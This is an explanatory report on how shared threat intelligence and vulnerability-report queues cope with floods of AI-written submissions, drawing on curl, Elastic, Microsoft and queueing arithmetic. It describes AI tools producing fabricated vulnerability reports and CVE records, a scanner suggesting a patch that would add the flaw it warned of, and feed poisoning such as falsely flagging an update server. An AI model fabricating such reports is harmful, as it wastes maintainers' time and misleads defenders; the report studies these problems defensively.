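# Keeping shared threat intelligence trustworthy under floods of machine-generated content

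## What is shared, who depends on it and what has changed

Threat intelligence is information about attacks, attackers and weaknesses that defenders share so that others can act on it. Banks, hospitals, software companies and government agencies exchange it because attackers reuse their tools, so a server used against one bank may well be used against another, and because a flaw in a widely used program exposes everyone who runs it. Much of the exchange concerns three kinds of item. An *indicator* is an observable sign of an attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). A *vulnerability report* is a message, usually private, that describes a security flaw to the people responsible for the software. A *CVE record* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public entry that gives one software vulnerability an identifier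 and a description.

Most people who receive these items act on them largely on trust. That trust had a practical basis, because writing a convincing vulnerability report used to require some understanding of the program, and anyone who understood it that well had probably found something. Language models can now write a fluent report on a flaw that does not exist. The strongest models also find many real flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026) write in *Bugmageddon?* that AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them since April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model. How much damage either development does depends on who handles an item before it reaches its users, and on whether any of those handlers test it.

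### An indicator, from a log to a firewall rule

Suppose an analyst at a bank notices that one of its computers has been contacting an unfamiliar internet address every ten minutes. She examines the machine, finds malicious software on it, and concludes that the address belongs to the server the attacker uses to control the infection. She records the address as an indicator. Anyone who later receives the indicator will be less able to judge whether she is right, because they will have only what she wrote down, without the log or the infected machine.

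The bank then posts the indicator to a sharing platform. Many organisations use MISP, open-source software in which members post indicators grouped by incident and choose who may see them. Others send indicators in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a shared format, over TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Indicator Information), a protocol for exchanging such data. OASIS, a standards body, maintains both. A STIX message can include context as well as the address itself. OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression* gives an example graph in which a named attacker uses a piece of malware in a campaign against a bank, the malware communicates with a domain, and an indicator points to the malware. The receiving software can confirm that such a message is well formed, but not that the domain is hostile.

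The indicator goes from the platform to other firms in the sector, often through an ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center), a membership body through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. In some sharing groups one organisation sends everything to subscribers, and in others the members send directly to one another, according to MITRE, a US non-profit. A *feed* is a regularly updated stream of indicators from one source. Governments supply indicators too. The US Department of Homeland Security sends them to companies and agencies through its Automated Indicator Sharing programme, according to the security firm DeepStrike. ISAC staff may remove obvious mistakes and add what they know about the attacker, but they don't have the bank's logs, so they mostly pass on what the bank reported.

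At another member company, software reads the feed and writes a firewall rule that blocks the address. Whether a person checks the rule first depends on the company. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) merges the designs of earlier intelligence systems into one typical pipeline, in which a skilled analyst reviews alerts before the organisation shares them. A company that loads a feed straight into its firewall has nobody reviewing the addresses before it blocks them. If the bank's analyst was wrong, and the address belongs to a hosting company that serves thousands of innocent websites, every subscriber that works this way blocks them all. Repetition makes the mistake harder to spot, because one analyst's report looks like five separate observations once five feeds carry it.

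### A vulnerability report, from a finder to a fix

The finder of a flaw may be a professional researcher, a customer, or someone who has run an AI tool on a program's source code. Finders write to the program's maintainers directly or go through a *bug bounty*, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd host these schemes. A platform may only forward reports, though some clients pay its staff to screen them first.

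The next step is *triage*, in which somebody decides whether the report is valid, how serious the flaw is and who should handle it. This is where the report's claim is tested. A vulnerability report describes what a program does with a certain input, so a triager can try to reproduce the behaviour by supplying that input and watching what happens. Reproduction doesn't prove that the flaw is a vulnerability, because a program can behave exactly as the finder described without any attacker gaining by it. The maintainers usually make the final decision, since they know what the program is meant to allow. If they accept the report, they write and release a fix, and the bounty scheme pays the finder.

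Indicators and CVE records can pass from their source to their final users without anyone running a test to check them. But a vulnerability report that leads to a fix is normally tested, and the testing takes time from the same people who write the fixes.

### A CVE record, from a request to a scanner

A finder or supplier who wants a public identifier for a flaw asks a CNA (CVE Numbering Authority), an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers and publish the records. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products; others are research firms, bug bounty companies or national response teams. The CNA whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to assign an identifier. When that CNA is the supplier, its engineers can check the claim against their own source code.

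A CVE identifier does not always mean that a vulnerability has been confirmed. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA should assign an identifier when it has "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, and the CNA judges what counts as reasonable. A CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign one anyway, so that people have a name for the issue when they discuss it. A CNA that is not the supplier should try to notify the supplier, but is not required to. A "CNA of last resort", which takes cases that no other CNA covers, may skip notifying suppliers that are not CNAs to save effort.

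MITRE is one such CNA and takes requests from the public. The requester must name what is affected, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. MITRE then assesses "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence. A supplier's refusal does not always end the matter. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, explains in *CVE Numbering Authority* that it first asks the responsible CNA and continues with the request itself if that CNA rejects or disputes the report.

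These rules are sensible for a catalogue, because a missing entry leaves defenders without a way to refer to a real flaw, while an unnecessary one used to waste a few minutes of a few readers' time. The rules are less sensible when software acts on every entry.

Published records flow into the NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NIST's analysts used to aim to *enrich* every record by adding severity scores, affected products and weakness types. The usual severity score is CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), a number from 0 to 10 calculated from attributes such as how complex the attack is and what privileges the attacker needs. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record, and stopped routinely adding its own score where the CNA had supplied one (NIST, 2026). Analysts now prioritise flaws in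 the KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of flaws that attackers have actually used. They also prioritise flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the US government classes as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026).

How much the NVD ever checked the truth of vulnerability records is debatable. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026), a researcher at the security company JFrog, says NVD analysts used to act as a safety net by validating incoming records. NIST describes the work more narrowly, as adding details that help professionals set priorities. An analyst who reads a record closely may well notice a problem, but, as Berger points out, no step in today's system requires anyone to reproduce the flaw.

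Some databases have people check their records. Curators at the GitHub Advisory Database, which feeds alerts to software developers, compare the affected versions with the project's release history and look for duplicates before they mark an entry as reviewed, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). These checks catch many problems, but a record can match the release history and still describe a flaw that does not exist.

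The records finally reach a company's vulnerability scanner, software that lists the programs on the company's machines and matches them against the records. A match means only that the record covers the installed version. Matching also needs standard product names, and Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* warns that some organisations' scanning relies on the names that NIST's analysts add. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that a "huge and growing" share of new records have no machine-readable identifier. With less enrichment, scanners therefore miss real flaws and fewer people check the false records.

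Sometimes nobody compares a vulnerability record with the code until it reaches its last recipient. In July 2026, one of the fabricated records about the database engine SQLite reached the Linux company Red Hat. Nair (2026) opened a ticket for the Fedora package, *Bug 2507902*, with the standard notice that package maintainers must find out for themselves whether the flaw affects them. Less than five hours later, Petr Khartskhaev called the record "completely bogus" and pointed out that the version it named did not yet contain the code. The SQLite project's lead, Hipp (2026), writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE had not contacted the developers.

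### Noise, poisoning and valid floods

*Noise* is invalid, duplicate or useless material that people submit without meaning to deceive anyone. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes a May 2026 complaint by Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, that the project's security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Requiring a little more work up front helps, because careless senders often won't do it. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept, meaning code or steps that demonstrate the attack. Leaving noise unchecked drives away the people whose reports matter. The security researcher Shubham Shah told the same outlet that he could no longer see himself sending original research to programmes that fail to distinguish him from a submitter with no credibility.

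*Poisoning* means deliberately planting false material so that people or systems act on it. (In machine learning, the word often means only corrupting a model's training data.) An attacker might report the address of a company's update server as malicious, so that every subscriber to a feed blocks it and stops receiving security fixes. Requiring more work from submitters does little to prevent this, since the attacker wants this particular item accepted and will fill in every field. Defenders need a second, independent source, evidence of where the item came from, and a limit on what any single source can trigger. Confirmed cases rarely become public, as Shafee and colleagues acknowledge. Their nearest examples are criminals and scammers who announce data breaches that never happened or resell old stolen data as new. These claims then enter intelligence feeds before anyone verifies them.

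In a *valid flood*, correct reports arrive faster than people can check them and fix the flaws they describe. During the surge of spring 2026, GitHub still assigned identifiers to between 91 and 94 per cent of the CVE requests it received, a rate in line with earlier years or better, but the time to process an advisory grew to a week and then, for many, to several weeks. Stricter entry rules would do harm here because almost every report they rejected would describe a real flaw. The remedies are more people, a queue ordered by risk, and reports that come with a patch. Installing every fix without examining it is not a solution either. Hendrix and Faler cite press reports that linked outages at several large organisations in November 2026 to the rush to patch.

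A real queue holds noise, valid floods and poisoning at once, and nobody can tell a sender's intent from the report alone. JFrog's researchers established that the SQLite records were false, but whether they were noise or poisoning depends on why someone published them. A team that tunes its rules only against noise will lose good reports when many valid ones arrive at once, and will let carefully written false reports through.

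### What it costs to write and what it costs to check

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At ten dollars per million tokens, a vulnerability report of 1,500 tokens, about two pages, costs a cent and a half to generate. A skilled reviewer needs perhaps half an hour to check a simple claim, and days for one that involves unfamiliar code or an unusual configuration. At sixty dollars an hour, the half-hour check costs thirty dollars, two thousand times what the sender spent.

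The burden also depends on the *confirmed rate*, the share of submitted reports that turn out to describe a real vulnerability. If a check takes *t* hours on average and a fraction *p* of the reports is real, a team spends *t/p* hours on checks for each real flaw it finds. With half-hour checks, that is one hour if half the reports are real and ten hours if one in twenty is.

False claims can also take longer to check than true ones. If a proof of concept crashes the program, the checker is nearly done. If nothing happens, the claim may be false, or the checker may have the wrong version or a missing setting, and each possibility takes time to rule out. To check six SQLite records, Berger and colleagues downloaded the source code, compiled official releases in isolated containers, ran the supplied attacks under a tool that detects memory errors, and compared the functions and line numbers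 in the advisories with the real code.

Published records have a milder form of the same problem. GitHub says a curator can validate a well-documented advisory in a few minutes, but has to search commits, changelogs and release tags when the advisory lacks version numbers. Jericho (2026) writes in *VDB Woes* that the two biggest hurdles in running a vulnerability database are the time that analysis takes, "which translates to team size", and the fact that the job never ends and keeps growing.

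Machines can do some of this checking. GitHub's curators use AI research tools but still make every decision themselves. The Linux company SUSE ran many of the SQLite records through Anthropic's Claude, which classified them as fabricated, Hipp reports. In August 2026, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising the NVD for AI-driven discovery (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Such tools shorten *t*, but they will not bring the cost of a check down to cents while a person has to answer for the verdict. Senders can also use the same models to write reports that pass a first check.

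The nearest precedents are email spam, fake accounts and link farms, which are groups of web pages that link to one another so that a search engine will rank them as popular. In each case forgers could easily make the thing that others relied on, so the people running the systems had to look for something that stayed hard to forge, such as a sender's long record of good conduct. Vulnerability reports are harder to judge than spam. Readers recognise spam at a glance, and millions of them pressing a "junk" button give a mail provider a steady supply of verdicts. Settling a vulnerability claim takes an experiment that few people can run, so anyone building a filter for vulnerability reports has far fewer verdicts to learn from.

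## Measuring the flood against the capacity to check it

Remedies for a flood of noise do harm when the reports are valid, so a team has to find out which kind of flood it faces before it tries to protect its queue. Six measurements usually distinguish the two, and a team can take them all from its own tracker. The fullest public record of these measurements comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published counts throughout the surge.

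### Six measurements

The six measures are the number of reports that arrive each week, the confirmed rate, the share of reports that describe a bug with no security consequence, the share that duplicate an earlier report, the hours of work per report, and the age of the oldest unread report.

Volume rises in any flood, but the confirmed rate falls when the reports are noise and holds steady or improves when they are valid. Telling the two apart takes many reports. Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* reports twelve HackerOne submissions in a week, none of them confirmed. If 15 per cent of reports were real, a batch of twelve would still contain no real one about one time in seven, and at 5 per cent this would happen more than half the time. A hundred reports are enough to tell 5 per cent from 15 with some confidence, but a small project may need months to collect them.

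Teams should also calculate the confirmation rate for each week's arrivals only after every report from that week has a verdict. Dividing this week's confirmations by this week's arrivals makes the rate drop whenever volume jumps, because verdicts come later than reports.

A duplicate takes less work to close than a new claim, but somebody still has to recognise it as a duplicate. Duplicates are also a warning, because an attacker can probably find a flaw that five people have reported.

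Hours per report should include the time of everyone who works on it. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Some of those people had only about three hours a week for the project.

Average response time covers only the reports that got a response, so a team that answers easy reports quickly and leaves the hard ones alone will see its average improve. Tracking the age of the oldest unread report guards against this misleading average.

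None of these numbers will reveal poisoning. Three carefully planted reports among several hundred don't move an average.

### What happened at curl

curl opened its bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through it, for which finders received more than $100,000. In earlier years somewhat more than 15 per cent of submissions described a real vulnerability, Stenberg (2026) writes, but the programme began to decline in the second half of 2024 and the rate fell below 5 per cent in 2025. Speaking at the FOSDEM conference, he put the change as one report in six before and one in 20 or 30 now, according to LWN, a Linux news site.

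In July 2025 the project was getting about two reports a week. Stenberg classed about a fifth of that year's submissions as "AI slop", and about 5 per cent had proved genuine, which left roughly three quarters that were neither. He suspected that AI had misled many of those senders too, in ways that were harder to spot.

The curl project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the reward for invented flaws, and moved its reports to GitHub. GitHub offered no way to publish invalid reports, among other gaps, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

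From March onwards, the confirmed rate was 15 to 16 per cent, at least as high as in 2024, and the volume of reports was about twice that of 2025, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. More capable AI models came out in the same weeks, so ending payments may explain only part of the improvement. By mid-April a report was arriving every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. On a public holiday in May, eighteen arrived within 24 hours, which would have been two months' worth two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*.

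The table below shows the estimated workload in both periods, using the 2025 figure of 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report.

| | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 8.4 |
| Confirmed rate | 5% | 15% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities a week | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Person-hours of checking a week | 3–24 | 13–101 |
| Person-hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability | 30–240 | 10–80 |

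Finding each real flaw took a third as many hours of checking, but the weekly hours spent on checking had still quadrupled. The project also had about thirteen times as many confirmed vulnerabilities to fix, document and announce. The 2026 hours are probably too low, because *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October (Stenberg, 2026), gives hours to days per issue and adds that better reports take longer. A maintainer may be able to reject a bad report on finding that the function it names doesn't exist, but has to understand a good one before judging whether the behaviour helps an attacker.

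By autumn, Stenberg was writing that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI. Many of these still weren't vulnerabilities. About 43 per cent of the year's reports described what the project calls "just a bug". Including confirmed vulnerabilities, well over half of the year's reports identified a real fault in the program.

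A batch from November shows why the share of ordinary bugs needs its own column. curl had enrolled in OSS-Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source code for flaws, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, or 11 per cent. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report suggested a patch that would have introduced the weakness it warned about. The batch's confirmed rate was below curl's average for the year, but 41 of the 45 findings, or 91 per cent, identified a real defect, which no team would want to filter out. Eleven were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them.

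The maintainers had also begun to classify more of the least serious cases as ordinary bugs, because they were tired of reports built on sequences of options that no real user would combine. That lowers the confirmed rate even if people send the same reports, so a team that changes its threshold should note the date next to its figures.

### Why other programmes measured something else

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". curl was also coping with a flood of reports that month, but most of those were accurate.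 Reports sent to Google before 1 October were unaffected, some flaws that touch its cloud products could still go through another programme, and the company promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google did not publish the share of reports it had confirmed as valid.

HackerOne, which receives reports for many programmes, had its busiest quarter on record in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). It received 2.3 times as many reports as a year earlier and 22 per cent more than in the second quarter. Lee, who runs the company's operations, also says that the ratio of good reports to bad is improving, but doesn't give the ratio. Throughput, the number of reports that move on from the "new" state, was about 2.4 times the previous year's in October, so the platform seems to have roughly kept pace with the increase in arrivals. These figures don't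 show whether its backlog shrank. If HackerOne was already falling behind in 2025, and throughput and arrivals have since grown at the same rate, its backlog would now be growing by more reports each week than it was then.

Lee gives several reasons why the surge hit some programmes harder. Anyone can submit to a public programme, including people who are only running a tool, whereas a private one accepts reports only from researchers it has invited. Open-source code draws still more reports because an AI scanner can read all of it. Several researchers then run similar scanners on the same repository and submit the same findings. Linus Torvalds's complaint about the Linux kernel's security list was largely about such duplicates.

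Those reasons don't explain everything. In 2025 reports to curl rose sharply, while those to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also ran public open-source programmes on HackerOne, stayed flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected money was a big part of the cause, but those programmes paid rewards too, and he concedes that the exact cause is unknown. Curl's fame may also have played a part. By April 2026 the difference had narrowed, and maintainers of more than two dozen projects, among them Firefox, Django and Wireshark, told him they were seeing the same rise.

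The number of invalid reports also depends on what a product is meant to do. Elastic, which makes search and security software, describes its bug bounty in *Agents vs. agents* (2026). Several Elastic features fetch data from other servers by design, and a scanner that doesn't know this will report them as a way to make the server send forged requests. Other reports are about exposed source code, although the product is open source. Programmes for such products will receive more invalid reports than curl does, however careful the senders are.

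The share of invalid reports can fall while the work of checking them grows, as Microsoft's figures show. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) reports them from a conference talk by Joe Miller about running the company's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had peaked at 42 per cent and then fallen to 24. At the present volume, 24 per cent means at least 2,400 hours of checking a month, enough to occupy about eighteen engineers for thirty hours a week. At a tenth of that volume, even the peak rate of 42 per cent would have taken only 420 hours a month, at an hour per report.

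### From reports to hours

Elastic publishes enough data to estimate the review workload for a whole programme. It received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical one. That is about 53 reports a week, or 27 to 53 hours of work, enough to occupy one full-time engineer or more. At the earlier rate of 600 to 850 reports a year, the work would take 6 to 16 hours a week, which one engineer could fit around other duties.

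Most of that time yields no fix. Elastic's automated triage now examines reports before an engineer decides on them, and it rejects roughly 70 per cent without trying to reproduce the flaw. If engineers rejected the same share by hand, they would spend 19 to 37 hours a week doing so.

The sender spends far less than the reviewer. Stenberg's October talk quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. A company that scans its own code can stop after the first hundred findings, but a maintainer whose program has been scanned by strangers doesn't have that choice.

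### How the queue grows

Suppose one engineer handles Elastic's reports and has 30 hours a week for triage after meetings and correspondence. At an average of 45 minutes per report, that is enough to clear 40 reports a week. If about 53 arrive, the backlog grows by about 13 every week. After half a year, 1,390 reports have come in and the engineer has cleared 1,040, which leaves 350. If the engineer takes them in order, a new report will wait almost nine weeks, and after another half-year at the same rate it would wait more than seventeen. The backlog will keep growing as long as reports arrive at this rate, because the engineer clears only 40 a week however many are waiting.

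Hiring just enough help to match the arrivals stops the backlog from growing, but the 350 reports and the wait of several weeks remain. Two engineers could clear 80 reports a week and eliminate the backlog in about thirteen weeks. A team therefore needs spare capacity to recover from a bad month, and the longer it waits to hire, the longer recovery takes.

A queue of unchecked reports forms well before the average rate of arrivals reaches the team's capacity. Reports come at irregular intervals, so an engineer may have nothing to triage on a quiet afternoon and can't save those idle hours for the next busy day.

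A short calculation gives its length. Let *τ* be the average time a check takes, *λ* the number of reports that arrive per hour of triage time, and *W* the average wait before a check begins. Each report spends *W* + *τ* in the system. A standard result called Little's law says that the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there, so a new report finds *λ*(*W* + *τ*) others ahead of it. Each of those takes *τ* to clear, which gives *W* = *λτ*(*W* + *τ*). The product *λτ* is the share of the team's capacity in use; call it *ρ*. Solving for the wait gives

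*W* = *τ* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

As *ρ* approaches 1 the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without bound. For the engineer who can clear 40 reports a week:

| Reports a week | Capacity in use | Average wait, in triage hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 32 | 80% | 3 |
| 36 | 90% | 6.75 |
| 38 | 95% | 14.25 |
| 39.6 | 99% | 74.25 |

The engineer would hardly notice an increase from 20 to 32 reports a week. But an increase from 36 to 39.6, which is only 10 per cent, raises the average wait from about one working day to more than twelve. A team that is 90 per cent busy therefore can't take on 10 per cent more reports without long delays.

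The formula assumes that reports arrive independently and that checking times vary only moderately. Both assumptions are optimistic. If nine checks in ten take 15 minutes and the tenth takes five and a quarter hours, the average is still 45 minutes, but the standard correction for uneven checking times makes every wait in the table two and a half times as long, because one hard report delays every report behind it. Reports also arrive in clumps. At an average of one report every 20 hours, eighteen independent reports in a single day would be practically impossible, so something must have connected the ones that reached curl in May, perhaps a new tool or a person working through the results of a scan. Stenberg cleared them quickly because nobody knew when the next such day would come.

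The age of the oldest unread report is a useful early warning because it starts to rise while the weekly totals still look manageable.

### What delay costs

Ellis argues that wrongly accepting a report wastes about an hour of somebody's time, while wrongly dismissing one can mean missing a real bug and losing the researcher's goodwill, and the next person to find the bug may not report it. Bugcrowd, which he helped build, designed its queues never to miss a real flaw, so every plausible report got the benefit of the doubt and an expert's time. This was manageable while plausible but wrong reports were rare.

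A report that waits too long has some of the same effects as one that is dismissed. If a flaw attracts a new independent finder every ten weeks on average, the chance that at least one more person finds it during a nine-week wait is about 59 per cent. The ten-week figure is invented, but a team with good records of duplicate reports could estimate its own.

Documented cases of a serious flaw lost in a triage queue are hard to find. In the closest case, the delay came from a limit Apple set in June 2026 on how many reports each researcher could keep open. Bynario, a security start-up in Milan, reached the limit after ChatGPT helped it identify more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026). The limit at first kept the company from reporting a real flaw in Screen Sharing, which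 lets someone control a Mac from another computer. Apple later contacted the researchers and shipped a fix on 27 July, so the delay lasted less than two months.

News coverage made the flaw sound worse than it was. An attacker needed the password to use it, as the security firm Calif points out in *No Country for Old Passwords* (2026). The same program contained two more serious flaws that required no password. One of them supports Ellis's worry about the next finder, because the person who discovered it never told Apple. Apple fixed that one in the July update as well, apparently without announcing it, and fixed the other in an emergency release on 6 August. Calif then compared the old and new versions of the program and had working attacks for both flaws within about four hours. Users therefore have little time to install a fix before attackers can use it to build an attack, and a team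 that clears its backlog creates a good deal of urgent work for everyone who has to install its fixes.

curl's worst flaw in years did get through a crowded queue. It could, under unlikely conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The report arrived on 15 September 2026 and the security team confirmed it within hours, Stenberg writes. The project then brought its next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October.

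A quick first look probably accounts for much of that speed. Over the last few years curl's team could quickly judge more than 90 per cent of submissions to be below high severity. If the same share held for the engineer with 53 reports a week, spending five minutes on each would take about four and a half hours, and full checks on the five or so that looked serious would take another four. The urgent reports would then hardly wait, even with the rest of the queue growing every week. HackerOne also routes the most critical reports to analysts first, and in October it validated 92 per cent of new critical reports within 24 hours. Triagers have to set the order by their own judgement, though, because researchers, according to Stenberg, practically never understate the severity of what they have found.

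Sorting protects the serious reports at the expense of the others, but it doesn't reduce anyone's working hours. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, on top of a schedule that already ran to 50 hours a week, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and worked through a backlog of contributions, and Stenberg received only one report privately, which he ignored. When the queue reopened on 3 August, he did not know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

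## Deciding who may submit, and at what cost

Closing the queue for a month, as curl did in July, keeps everyone out, including anyone who has found something serious. Most programmes want a narrower control that deters bulk submitters but admits honest newcomers. They have tried controls ranging from ending payments to asking for a passport. One way to compare these is to work out what a bulk submitter could expect to earn under each.

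### The submitter's sum

Someone who submits for money can expect to gain

*reports × chance of payment × reward − cost of submitting*

The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne scheme that funded curl's awards for years, paid $1,843 for a medium-severity flaw until May 2026 (Lyons, 2026, *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*). Suppose a bulk submitter sends 200 AI-written reports, one in a hundred earns that reward, and each costs $3, mostly for the few minutes spent pasting it in and answering questions. The submitter earns $3,686 and spends $600, for a net gain of $3,086. An honest newcomer with one well-tested report and an even chance of payment can expect about $919 after the same $3 cost, leaving aside research time, which is already spent.

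Only the reward is a real figure, but the conclusion holds even if the others change a lot. If each report costs three dollars, bulk submission is profitable as long as at least one in about 600 succeeds. If software does all the work for a cent and a half per report, one in 120,000 is enough.

The table applies one control at a time to the same two people.

| Control | Bulk submitter | Newcomer |
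|---|---|---|
| None | $3,086 | $919 |
| Reward cut to $297 | −$6 | $146 |
| No reward | −$600 | −$3 |
| $20 deposit, returned if the report is valid | −$874 | $909 |
| One account per person, banned after ten invalid reports | about $154 | $919 |
| Three reports, then a 90-day pause | $46 per 90 days | $919 |
| Invitation only | $0 | $0 |

Deposits and lower rewards make each bulk report lose money on average. The ban and the pause leave each report as profitable as before and limit only how many one person can send, so they fail if that person can open fifty accounts. They also do little against a thousand people who each send three reports. This is a real possibility, because most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never reported to it before, as Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

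### What the fight against spam found

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor (1992) made an early proposal for fighting email spam in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle for every message, and the recipient's computer could check the solution almost instantly. Someone who sends twenty messages a day would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer who sends millions would need many more machines.

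Adam Back's Hashcash, released in 1997, makes email senders spend computing time on each message. The sender's computer tries different numbers in the message header until the header's hash begins with 20 zero bits. This takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the result with a single hash. The header includes the recipient's address and the date, so a spammer can't reuse one solution for many people.

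In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton (2004) asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They calculated the difficulty in two ways, from what spammers earned and from the computing power spammers could steal by hijacking machines, and got similar answers. They then looked at records from a large internet provider and found that puzzles this hard would stop significant numbers of legitimate senders from sending as much as they did. Debin Liu and Jean Camp (2006) replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* that the scheme could succeed if senders with a good reputation got easier puzzles.

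Spam turned out to earn very little per message. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and altered some of its spam so that the links led to harmless copies of the advertised shops. Almost 350 million pharmacy emails over 26 days led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,732 in total. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have exceeded that. But the senders were using hijacked computers, so having to spend computing time on each message would not have cost them money.

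Vulnerability reports are much more valuable to fake. In the example above, each bulk report brings in $18.43 before costs, more than two million times what each of those emails earned. A Hashcash puzzle would add a tiny fraction of a cent to that submitter's three dollars in costs. A puzzle hard enough to matter would be a greater burden for someone with an old laptop than for someone who already rents data-centre machines to run scans.

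For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed spam links to the shops, bought goods and traced which banks took the money. A handful of banks processed payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software in the study. A spammer can replace a blocked domain name within hours, but a new bank willing to take such payments is much harder to find. Bounty programmes are in a stronger position than the anti-spam researchers because they make the payments themselves and can stop.

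### Ending or redirecting payments

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg gave invented reports as one reason for stopping the payments. He had also come to feel that many human reporters were acting in bad faith, twisting whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and arguing for it at length without ever offering a fix. He believed the best researchers would keep reporting without the money. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for his use of AI, thought ending the bounty was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

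The decision also cost curl money, because the project had been receiving a fifth of the Internet Bug Bounty's money for each award. Among researchers, the loss fell mainly on a few people. By late 2024, 27 people had shared $84,260, and five of them had received 69 per cent of it. Limiting the scheme to those five would have kept most of the incentive, but all five had once been strangers to the project, and the other 22 had earned about $25,800 for their reports.

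A smaller reward is a compromise, and the table shows why it can work. The bulk submitter falls just short of breaking even at $297, the Internet Bug Bounty's new rate for a medium-severity flaw. The scheme also cut its critical award from $9,250 to $2,257. Researchers care a good deal about how a programme introduces such a cut. Lyons describes a researcher who reported a flaw, waited months in the scheme's backlog, and then received the reduced amount. GitHub, which lowered its public rates in July 2026, paid the old rates for reports already in its queue.

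HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings, because automated tools make them easy to find. She told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that total payouts to researchers still rose 26 per cent year over year in the first half of 2026. Programmes seem to be moving money from easy findings to difficult ones, which hurts newcomers more than experts, since beginners usually start with the easy ones.

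Another option is to pay only for fixes. When Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, it pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its projects, as Markovic reports. How much a patch requirement raises the cost of submitting depends on who writes the patch. The bulk submitter in the example loses $2,914 if each patch takes half an hour at sixty dollars an hour, but still makes $2,886 if a model writes each one for a dollar.

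Patches have the advantage that machines can check them first. Stenberg says curl's maintainers needn't spend time on a proposed code change until it has passed about 200 automated checks. But those checks only test whether the change breaks the program, so a patch for an imaginary flaw can pass them all. Requiring a patch also excludes newcomers who can demonstrate a flaw but don't know the code well enough to fix it.

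Some submitters want something other than money. Bugcrowd has seen attempts to train AI systems on its verdicts, which lets submitters benefit from a review even when the report is bad. Others want a CVE in their name. In February 2026, when no bounty was at stake, a reporter used MITRE's dispute process to challenge curl's refusal to assign a CVE for a bug it had already fixed. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before ruling on 24 June that no CVE was due.

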